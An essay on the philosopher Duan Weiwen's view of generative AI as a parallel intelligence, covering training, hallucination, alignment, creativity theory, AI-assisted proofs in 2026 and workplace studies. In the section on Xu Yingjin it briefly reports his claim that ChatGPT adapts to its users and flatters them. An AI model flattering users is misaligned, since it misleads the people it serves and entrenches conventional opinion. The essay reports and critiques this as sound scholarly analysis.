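# Duan Weiwen on generative AI and large models after ChatGPT

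## Who Duan Weiwen is and what he was responding to

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a philosopher of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), China's national research academy for the social sciences. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he turned to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code after training on large amounts of existing material. He asks whether such systems are intelligent and creative and, if they are, what people should do about their own abilities. He has also written on how governments and international bodies should regulate AI.

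Duan's longest treatment of these questions is a 2024 paper on lifelong creativity, *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养*, written with the philosopher Yu Meng. They describe generative AI as an intelligence parallel to human intelligence. Later that year, Duan alone published *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, an article on artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks.

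### Career

Duan took a bachelor's degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile, *Weiwen Duan*. At the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), he has directed the Institute of Philosophy's department of philosophy of science and technology and a research centre for science, technology and society. He also holds a chair in the School of Philosophy at the academy's university, where Yu Meng also works. He has been a visiting scholar at Oxford, Pittsburgh and the Colorado School of Mines.

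Duan's books show a long interest in how technology affects ordinary life. The earliest that the Berggruen Institute lists, from 2001, is about technology and the "life world", the philosophical term for the world as people experience it day to day. He followed it with books on the ethics of cyberspace in 2002, the foundations of contemporary science in 2014, and *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* in 2020. By then he was working mainly on the ethics of big data and AI, and he served as a deputy chairman of a national committee of big data experts. As a Berggruen fellow in 2020 and 2021, he studied facial recognition. He planned to lead the drafting of a report on what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology, while drawing on China's own philosophical background.

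Duan was studying AI before ChatGPT. From 2017 he led a large state-funded project on the philosophy of the "intelligence revolution", and he and Yu still credit that grant in their 2024 paper. He already had, at least in outline, the questions he later raised about ChatGPT and its successors.

He has also stayed close to policy. He contributed to WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection of essays from a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and a Shenzhen science association. His author's note there lists a further professorship at an institute for the ethics of science and technology at Fudan University in Shanghai. In July 2026 a team from that institute named him as one of the expert advisers to its report on the risks of superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*.

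### How a large language model produces text

Chinese writers usually speak of "large models" (大模型), very large neural networks trained on broad data. A large language model is the kind that works on text. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and much of the progress before ChatGPT came from adding more of them. In February 2023, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报) reported that OpenAI's GPT series had grown from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in 2020.

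In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (2023), the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin divides the making of ChatGPT into pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Most of the learning happens in pre-training. Developers collect a huge amount of text from the internet and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train the network to predict the next token in a stretch of text. In Xu's example, a system with enough training will predict that 而且 ("but also") follows 不但 ("not only"), although nobody has taught it grammar.

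The network's error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this step over the whole body of text.

To write an answer, the model runs the same prediction in a loop. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers), adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

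P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

After pre-training, a model will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. The remaining stages, which Xu groups together as adjustment by humans, address this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample questions, and developers train the model further on them. For reward modelling, people rank several answers to the same question, and developers train a second network to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces new answers, the second network scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. These methods were already public when ChatGPT appeared. Zhang Cheng, an information management scholar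 at Fudan, told Wenhui Daily that in March 2022 he had seen OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a very similar system, with a diagram almost identical to the one on ChatGPT's web page.

It is harder to explain why predicting the next word produces text that makes sense and is not just grammatical, and Chinese scholars disagree about the reason. The linguist Yuan Yulin (2025) argues in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* that written language holds a great deal of information about how people deal with objects and sensations. His test cases are sentences with the noun "table" or the adjective "hungry". He thinks a language model that learns to predict such sentences well can build an approximate model of the world behind them. Xu, by contrast, thinks ChatGPT at most statistically imitates the way people organise their knowledge.

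### Hallucination

Hallucination is the usual name for fluent model output that is false or made up. Chen Bing (2023), a reporter for the magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, collected some Chinese cases. One chatbot said that Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were two different writers and briefly described each, although Chinese schoolchildren learn that Lu Xun is Zhou Shuren's pen name. Shi Yong, a data scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave ChatGPT a poem he had written, and it attributed the poem once to the Tang poet Wang Zhihuan and once to Lu Xun. When the magazine asked a chatbot for experts in a certain field, it listed eight people at eight institutions, each with a speciality. The magazine checked with the universities and found that none of the eight existed.

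The training procedure largely explains this. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people actually wrote, and the formula above includes no term for truth. A plausible name followed by a plausible university is therefore a good continuation of a request for experts. The later stages help somewhat, because people can mark down the false answers they recognise as false.

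Xu traces hallucination to a deeper cause. He argues that human claims to knowledge are yes-or-no, whereas a system that has only degrees of probability has no clear line between knowing and not knowing, and so no natural point at which to stop and answer "I don't know". The legal scholar Ji Weidong, in his essay for WFEO-CEIT, connects hallucination with generalisation, the ability of a system with limited training data to handle an unlimited range of new inputs. A model that could only repeat its training data would invent nothing, but it could not answer a new question either. Xu therefore treats hallucination as a design defect, while Ji treats it as a side effect of a useful ability. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that better models would hallucinate less often but not stop altogether.

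### Human–machine alignment

Chinese authors use "human–machine alignment" (人机对齐) to mean making an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and values. Ji Jiaming, Qiu Tianyi and colleagues at Peking University define AI alignment in general similarly in *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (2024). They say an aligned system should be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. They also distinguish forward alignment, which covers training a system, from backward alignment, which covers checking and governing it afterwards. Training on human rankings, as was done with ChatGPT, is the most familiar method of forward alignment.

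Another useful distinction in the WFEO-CEIT collection is between the technical problem of getting values into a system and the normative problem of deciding whose values they should be. A company can make progress on the technical problem without addressing the normative one. Wang Xiaohong, whose essay follows Duan's in the collection, points out that even a widely shared principle like "human-centric" AI leads to different practices in different cultures.

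Duan and Yu use "alignment" more broadly than the Peking University group. For them, it includes calibrating a system's output against both the world it describes and what people want. In their usage, the invented experts would count as a failure of alignment as well as a hallucination.

### ChatGPT in China in early 2023

ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, though people there found ways around the restriction. In February 2023 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large technology companies not to give the public access to ChatGPT. The newsletter Pekingnology repeated the report in *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* without confirming it. Chinese internet users still discussed ChatGPT widely.

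The search company Baidu moved first among Chinese firms. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in February that its chatbot, Ernie Bot (文心一言), would open to the public in March and be added to Baidu's search engine. Wenhui Daily had reported by 26 February that Alibaba was testing a chatbot among its staff, that JD, Huawei and NetEase had confirmed work on similar products, and that the speech technology company iFlytek planned to put the technology into its learning devices in May. Ji Weidong cites a count of 79 Chinese language models by May 2023, 34 of them general-purpose, but calls it incomplete.

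Officials welcomed the technology. At a press conference on 24 February, Chen Jiachang of the Ministry of Science and Technology said ChatGPT showed that large language models had acquired some features of general AI. He promised support for the industry and a system to keep AI secure and controllable. The minister, Wang Zhigang, added that China takes ethical measures for every new technology.

Experts were more divided. Wenhui Daily reported that some saw ChatGPT as a technological leap that surpassed Chinese work, while others thought Chinese companies already had the underlying techniques. Zhang Cheng was closer to the second group. He credited ChatGPT's success largely to product design and noted that OpenAI had chosen casual chat, which does not demand much accuracy. He also said that ChatGPT produces orderly rearrangement, not real creation, a view close to the one Duan and Yu later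 argued against. Yi Weidong, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more enthusiastic and expected such systems to free people for more creative work. But he found ChatGPT's Chinese answers inadequate, which he attributed to a shortage of Chinese training data.

Some of the alarm was political. Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng, of the Communication University of China, warned that ChatGPT could become a weapon in "cognitive warfare", the contest to shape what foreign publics believe. Part of their evidence was an exchange that circulated on Chinese social media, in which ChatGPT supposedly said the United States could shoot down a stray Chinese civilian balloon but denied China the same right. The writer of Pekingnology asked ChatGPT the same questions and could not reproduce the double standard. The exchange may still have been real, since answers vary from one run to the next,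 but it is poor evidence of a settled bias.

The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had a similar worry. The South China Morning Post reported that the regulator's annual review of digital development warned that careless adoption of the new technologies could lead to "value penetration", the official term for ideological influence from Western states. In July 2023 the government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services.

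### The texts

Duan's signed texts on the subject all date from 2024, so they are considered views rather than first reactions. In their opening lines, Duan and Yu mention OpenAI's later model GPT-4 and its video generator Sora, and they are responding to these systems as much as to the original ChatGPT.

| Work | Date | Co-author | Kind | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimizing the Development of Artificial Intelligence through More Proactive Governance", in WFEO-CEIT | January 2024 | None | Short policy essay, in English | Full text |
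| Duan and Yu, on lifelong creativity | 2024, no. 2 (received 2 March) | Yu Meng | Paper in *Studies on Science Popularization* (科普研究) | Full text |
| Duan, on general AI and the plasticity of human intelligence | September 2024 | None | Article in *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) | Abstract |

Some of these texts are more substantial than others. The paper with Yu is a ten-page philosophical argument that draws on other people's experiments and reports no new ones. It appeared in a special issue on generative AI and the public communication of science, planned jointly by the journal and Duan's institute, which helps explain its emphasis on education. The three-sentence abstract of the September article gives Duan's conclusions without his reasoning. The policy essay concerns AI governance in general, and Duan mentions generative AI by name only once, in connection with jobs and education.

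The World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023) also lists Duan among the several dozen members of its working group. Staff of a government-affiliated research academy edited the text. His listing is evidence that he took part in the Chinese policy discussion that year, but not of what he thought.

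## Whether generative AI is intelligent and creative

Duan and Yu ask what kind of intelligence generative AI is. They think most arguments about machine intelligence go wrong by taking human intelligence as the standard and asking whether AI has it. They consider generative AI an intelligent agent in its function, because it takes in information and produces new content as people do. In its relation to people, they see it as half of a "centaur", a pairing in which person and machine make up for each other's weaknesses.

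### Parallel intelligence

Duan and Yu reach the functional answer that generative AI is a parallel intelligence, which does similar work to human intelligence by a different mechanism. They argue that it is not just a tool, because a tool carries out commands with predictable results and nobody can predict what a large model will write. They also argue that it is not a copy of the human mind, because it handles far more data and handles it differently. The point about tools is weak, since dice are unpredictable too. The range and quality of what models produce would have been better evidence.

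They describe how the mechanisms differ. People build grammatical sentences out of words, relying on concepts and a sense of the social setting. People also have bodies, and what they see and hear already has a meaning for them before they start to reason about it, so two people can interpret the same experience differently and make different things out of it. A model has no body and no past. It works in a space of probabilities, and the only explanation for any output is that it was the most likely to achieve the goal.

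Their example comes from board games. In Chinese chess, a player moves a horse, the equivalent of a knight, to open up its paths. In Go, a player gives up a corner to gain influence over the rest of the board. A program makes either move because it gives the highest probability of winning. On this view, the human reasons are rules of thumb for players who cannot calculate dozens of moves ahead.

In this example, Duan and Yu mistakenly think a program can calculate as far as the last move. Go has far too many positions for that. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked some way ahead and then used a neural network to estimate who would win from there. That estimate is fairly similar to an experienced player's intuition.

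A bigger problem is that the example mixes up two probabilities. A Go program in position *s* looks for the move *a* with the highest P(win | *s*, *a*). A language model that has only been pre-trained uses the next-token probability, P(*w* | preceding text). Only the Go program has a goal. Reinforcement learning gives a language model something like a goal, but ChatGPT's was to please human raters.

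A system that only imitated people would hardly ever have played AlphaGo's most famous move, Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, but played it because its search found that the move was likely to win.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Duan and Yu begin their discussion of creativity with *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI. Boden held that creativity is a normal part of human intelligence and comes in three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in a poetic image, a collage or a cuckoo's call in a symphony. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style or way of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.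 The chemist August Kekulé did this when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, while his colleagues thought of such molecules as chains. Boden did not rank the three kinds, and she saw no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it.

| Kind | Boden's expectation for machines | What Duan and Yu think large models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | The hardest: a computer can combine ideas endlessly but lacks the knowledge of the world to discard the worthless ones | Large models have partly solved the problem of world knowledge |
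| Exploratory | Possible, but it takes advanced AI and expert knowledge of the field | Models have gained expertise, and "AI scientists" are becoming research partners |
| Transformational | Possible, because a program can contain rules for changing its own rules | Still open: a system that could make and change rules would be at the threshold of general AI, with much greater risks |

Boden thought the difficulty in combining things lies in selection. For that reason, she did not believe that combination is what computers do best, although most people would guess that it is. Selection is also the weakest part of Duan and Yu's own theory.

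They also cite test results, opening their paper with the finding that the best large models score among the top 1 per cent of human responses on standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Their references include a 2023 study by Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, who gave GPT-4 the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. Psychologists have used these tests since the 1960s. Test-takers do open-ended tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, and their answers are scored for number, variety and rarity.

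A high score is less impressive than it sounds, because a system trained on more text than anyone could read has an obvious advantage in finding answers that few people give. The tests also leave out most of the work of choosing one idea and carrying it through. Duan and Yu say that people go from divergent to convergent thinking, narrowing many ideas down to one aim, and that generative AI lacks this ability. So the tests measure the part of creativity at which, on their theory, machines should do well.

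### Creation as actualised potential

Duan and Yu define creation with the Chinese phrase 无中生有, "making something out of nothing". Following Hegel, they take this to mean making actual what already existed in the producer as a potential, not simply that something once absent now exists. They quote the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who held that making the potential actual is always genuine creation. On this view, a large model contains its poems and pictures as potentials before anyone prompts it. A human creator has to gather knowledge and materials first, so the potential exists only just before the creative act.

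As a rough measure, Duan and Yu add that the less probable a product is, the more creative it is. This can be expressed as surprise, −ln *p*, using the logarithm that defines a model's training error. Suppose that a model gives a certain metaphor a probability of 0.2 in its context, while a particular reader would have given it 0.0001. The surprise is about 1.6 for the model and 9.2 for the reader, who would find the metaphor much more creative. Duan and Yu conclude that a model's work is not very creative from its own standpoint, but can be highly creative from the standpoint of people, whose knowledge is only "local". This is the best idea in the paper, because it explains how a model that only follows probabilities can still produce something new to people.

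Improbability alone does not fully define creativity. A random string of letters is extremely improbable for everyone, but nobody would call it creative. The usual definition therefore requires a creative product to be useful as well as new. Duan and Yu regard usefulness as a restriction people impose to avoid wasting effort, and they think AI can ignore it because it produces ideas with so little effort. But they then want people to select the useful or beautiful outputs, which reintroduces the requirement as a second step.

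Deleuze's work also poses a difficulty for Duan and Yu's argument. A language model gives some probability, however small, to every string of tokens, so everything anyone could write, including nonsense, is "potential" in it. In *Difference and Repetition*, which Duan and Yu quote, Deleuze separates the virtual from the merely possible. The merely possible is already complete except that it does not exist, and bringing it into existence creates nothing new. Duan and Yu do not show, as they would need to, that a model's potential is more than a list of possible strings.

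### "Full data" and the patent dilemma

The contrast between the model's knowledge and people's local knowledge depends on an assumption that Duan and Yu call "full data" (全数据), which is that AI can obtain nearly all the data in the world if people allow it.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Companies and governments keep a lot of data private, and many practical skills have never been written down, as the two philosophers recognise when they discuss tacit knowledge. A model also doesn't store its training data as a library stores books, so it can garble that data. The chatbot that invented eight experts had very probably been trained on plenty of real university web pages.

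The argument about novelty needs only a weaker assumption. To surprise a reader, a model only has to draw on things the reader does not know, which large models easily do.

The weaker assumption is not enough to support what Duan and Yu say about patents. An invention normally qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. Drawing on a 2022 article in *Nature* by Alexandra George and Toby Walsh, Duan and Yu argue that a human examiner knows too little to judge whether an AI's invention is obvious, while an AI examiner that knew almost everything would find every such invention obvious.

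The claim about the AI examiner fails even if the AI has all the data. Patent law already imagines a skilled person who knows all the relevant published work, and many inventions are still not obvious to that person, because knowing all the pieces doesn't mean seeing how they fit together. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to one of its models and released results on 372 of them. The other problems were evidently not obvious to a model trained on a vast amount of published mathematics. The worry about human examiners is harder to dismiss, because they will now have to work out what is obvious to a skilled person who has AI to help.

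### Xu Yingjin's objection

Xu Yingjin, the philosopher who traces hallucination to a design defect, rejects nearly all of this. In a second article from 2023, *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件*, he says ChatGPT combines old chatbot technology with deep learning and involves no real scientific innovation. He attributes its success to training on an enormous amount of human text.

Xu's main argument, which does not depend on that verdict, is that training pushes the network towards answers that people have approved. The opinions it treats as correct are therefore those most people accept, and the views of a few dissenters drop out. Xu argues that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, it would always have classed Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as wrong.

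Xu borrows Heidegger's idea of *das Man*, the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat without thinking. He gives four reasons why ChatGPT strengthens the influence of *das Man*. First, raters, including workers in Kenya earning less than two dollars an hour, have to judge quickly and so fall back on conventional views. Second, OpenAI's political leanings get into ChatGPT. Third, the training data is always from the past, and in Xu's own trials ChatGPT could not properly handle events after 2021. Fourth, the system adapts to its users and flatters them.

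Xu also tested ChatGPT on 17 February 2023 by asking it to write the last conversation between Brutus and Caesar in the style of Shakespeare. It made Brutus a weak man driven by irresistible forces, who hoped that Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven, although both men lived before Christianity. When Xu asked separately why Brutus had killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook answer, but it had not used that knowledge in the scene. Xu then specified that Brutus was acting half for politics and half because the two men loved the same woman. In the new version, Caesar has to point out the contradiction, and Brutus announces that his love has gone beyond politics.

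Xu wrote his own dialogue for comparison. His Brutus keeps insisting on political reasons but reveals his real motive by losing his temper at the woman's name. Xu argues that people who deceive themselves cannot state their real motive, so a writer has to show it indirectly. He predicted that later versions of ChatGPT would fail at this too, partly because models learn from short passages and cannot follow the connections across a whole novel.

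The ChatGPT dialogues are as bad as Xu says. But they come from one task on one early model, and Xu himself judged them against his own writing. His technical reason for the prediction also no longer holds, because since 2024 some models have been able to take in a text as long as *War and Peace*. That does not prove that they can portray self-deception well, which would have to be tested through blind comparisons with human writers.

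The Copernicus argument is stronger. It applies to any system that learns only from what people have written and approved, but not to a Go program that learns from winning or a model that learns from problems whose answers a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that one of its models had shown the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be false. The hypothesis puts a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. Most specialists had assumed it was true, so a machine that could only repeat common opinion would not have disproved it.

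The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the idea that language models merely repeat in the title of a November 2026 post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive term for a language model, dating from 2021. Xu's argument is still largely persuasive in politics, ethics and literature, where no computer can check the answer and training relies more on people's ratings.

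### Whether models know what they are talking about

Duan and Yu pay more attention to an objection from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, that AI systems do not know what they are talking about. Smith argues that to know this, a system would have to recognise that there is a world, that its representations are about that world, and that it must defer to the world when they do not match it.

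Duan and Yu begin their reply with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 blog post by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that general methods relying on computing power had repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into programs, in chess, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity themselves. Duan and Yu infer that computation may be a general route to general AI. They accept Smith's point that such a system needs calibrating against the world, and say that human–machine alignment is meant to do this.

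This does not really answer Smith. Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best, and a system could perform very well without knowing that its symbols refer to anything. Alignment by human ratings calibrates a model to what the raters believe, which is what Xu complains about.

A recent case in physics shows why the distinction matters. OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five experts examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but that it is harder to determine whether the theorem is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory.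 The experts formulated stronger tests, and the proof passed them. People had to make sure that the theorem was about the right theory, as Smith would have expected, although human authors also sometimes prove less than they announce.

### The mathematical results of late 2026

In 2024 Duan and Yu wrote that generative AI could not yet create independently, because people had to give it prompts or problems. They compared it to a baby that still needed guidance, and expected this to last for a long time but not forever. Mathematics is a good place to test the claim because a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, so there is little dispute about whether an AI has succeeded.

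People gave the most guidance in the most famous case. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs by the next day.

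In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the approach, combining two quite different ideas, and found the right setting for it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and thinks current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Alpöge works for Claude's maker and Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry, yet both describe a person setting the direction, which makes the collaboration a good example of Duan and Yu's centaur.

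A mathematician also contributed to Google DeepMind's early December result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts how badly unique factorisation, the rule that a number breaks into primes in only one way, fails in certain larger number systems. Mathematicians settled the case of the prime 3 in 1971 and were then stuck for 55 years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The new proof deals with the prime 5. Two systems of AI agents worked it out using an unreleased version of Gemini 4, with Carlo Pagano of Concordia University as the only human collaborator. The papers credit the arguments themselves to one of those systems, Cogentic, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*.

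OpenAI's release of 6 October seems to have involved much less guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, and 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. But it published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the other prompts contained. There is even less information about how far people steered the model in the Yang–Mills proof, since the experts' statement deals only with correctness and credit.

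In August 2026, Anthropic's staff set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its approaches. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved something new about the function involved, a result Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request.

Duan and Yu's statement still holds if read literally, because people chose the problems. But mathematicians often work on problems that someone else posed, and nobody thinks this makes the proofs less their own. If most of the October prompts did little more than state the problem, then AI was creating independently in the ordinary sense less than three years after the two philosophers wrote that it could not.

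It is less clear which of Boden's kinds of creativity the proofs involve. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection, which makes the proof combinational, the kind that Boden thought hardest for machines. It could also be transformational, but mathematicians have to understand the proof before they can tell. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians already understand a weaker AI result about the same function, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

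Duan and Yu go too far when they say there is no similarity in how human and artificial intelligence operate. A proof of 17 million lines that nobody has read through does look like the product of a parallel intelligence, but Alpöge and Claude could work together because they used the same mathematical concepts. As Marcus points out, they also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing in Lean.

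The mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The comparison is apt because AlphaGo could aim to win the game, and the system behind the proof could aim for a proof that Lean accepts, rather than for human approval. Few fields have a goal like that, which is why Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to biology or business. The same doubt applies to Xu's Brutus.

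## What generative AI changes in knowledge, work and education

Duan and Yu are interested in creativity partly because people who write, draw and design for a living need to know which of their abilities will still be valuable if machines can do these things too. They start from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who feared that machines would strip people of their skills, and from economists who thought creative workers were fairly safe. Duan and Yu think generative AI shows that the economists were too optimistic.

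### Loss of skill and Polanyi's paradox

Stiegler held that technology gradually takes over people's bodily skills, their sensibility and their understanding. He called this "proletarianisation" because it happened early on to factory workers, whose craft knowledge passed into the machines. Drawing on Walter Benjamin's work on mechanical reproduction, he argued that mass culture had similarly deprived art lovers of their inner feeling for how art comes about and turned them into consumers. More recently, he thought, algorithms had begun to take over understanding, which for Kant is the ability to bring what people perceive under concepts. For example, a bank clerk who simply passes on a computer's credit score no longer has to judge the applicant.

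The economists theorised that technical change favours people with skills, and that automation disturbs cognitive and creative work relatively little. One reason is Polanyi's paradox, named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked that people know more than they can tell. To automate a task in the old way, a programmer had to write down its rules. Nobody can write down the rules for a good joke or a tactful negotiation, so this kind of work looked safe. Duan and Yu note that the advice on education was therefore to cultivate art, writing, scientific research and negotiation. Sun (2023), in *Reinventing Work and Education*, describes the same assumption about creative jobs and regards ChatGPT as a break with it.

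Duan and Yu say that generative AI removes the protection, and they point to its visible effects on graphic designers, writers and even film directors, but they give no figures. There is better evidence from customer support, which also depends on skills that are hard to put into words. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who received an AI assistant at different times, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Nobody had to turn the best agents' technique into rules for the assistant, but in the abstract of an early version, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that the assistant spreads "the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers".

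This only works if the skill leaves a record. A chat with a customer leaves a complete one, whereas a nurse's way of calming a frightened patient leaves hardly any. Polanyi's paradox therefore still protects some work, but the protection now depends on whether anyone has recorded the skill rather than whether anyone can explain it. Duan and Yu miss this because they assume "full data", meaning that AI can draw on nearly everything. The protection could shrink quickly, since employers can start recording such skills.

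### Who gains at work

According to Duan and Yu, recent research shows that large models make everyone more efficient and creative at work, and that the less skilled gain most. This claim can be checked against three studies.

Another study of support agents, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Some agents on its Taobao platform received an assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agents could use, change or ignore the drafts. Because some ignored them, Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using the assistant separately from the effect of having access to it.

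In the third study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Before writing, the participants took a short creativity test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Some then wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. "Usefulness" meant roughly whether a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book.

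| Study | Average effect of AI | Weaker performers | Strongest performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 15 per cent more problems solved per hour | Faster and better work | Slightly faster, slightly worse work |
| Ni and colleagues | Faster service and higher customer ratings; no significant change in how many customers came back with the same problem within three days | The largest gains in speed and ratings | Lower ratings and more customers coming back |
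| Doshi and Hauser (up to five ideas) | Novelty up 8.1 per cent, usefulness up 9.0 per cent | Novelty up 10.7 per cent, usefulness up 11.5 per cent | Little effect |

Duan and Yu are right that the less skilled gain most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent in a 2023 version of their paper. But not everyone gains. The best writers gained almost nothing from the AI, and the best agents at Alibaba did worse with it.

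Ni and colleagues think the Alibaba result arose because the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they stayed away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly in its later stages. Laziness and too much trust in the assistant do not fit as an explanation, because the best agents used it less than their colleagues did and were more sceptical of it.

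These results give Stiegler's theory mixed support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that workers learned from the assistant, which is the opposite of losing skill. The Alibaba experiment is harder to interpret. The assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat, yet agents also replied faster and led more of the conversation afterwards, which may reflect learning or just the benefit of a good start. Another finding from customer support fits Stiegler's theory better. The best agents' know-how has passed into a system that helps their colleagues and makes their own service slightly worse.

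The studies cannot show whether AI destroys jobs, because they measure how people perform a task they already have. Researchers also disagree about who is most at risk. Ni and colleagues cite warnings, from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger among others, that generative AI may favour experienced workers where it complements their knowledge. Chen Zhuo and Chen Yunsong (2026), in *大模型时代*, reviewed sociological research on large models, including their effects on labour, and ended by calling for empirical studies.

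Duan and Yu expect generative AI to displace some people while others find new kinds of work. They cite the camera as a precedent. It pushed painters who specialised in realistic pictures to look for other work, which led to new schools of painting. Meanwhile, photography became a trade and then an art.

This shows that new occupations can appear, but not that there will be enough of them or that the people who lose their old jobs will get them. The analogy also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. A camera could not learn to be a photographer, but if generative AI is becoming a relatively independent creator, as Duan and Yu think, it could take up many of the new occupations as well.

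### Average creativity and the variety of ideas

Duan and Yu describe the output of large models as the first appearance of humanity's overall "average creativity". A model learns from the work of a huge number of people and makes the result available to anyone. Duan and Yu think this raises knowledge production to a new level, because people can start from the combined work of others and explore automated ways of synthesising it.

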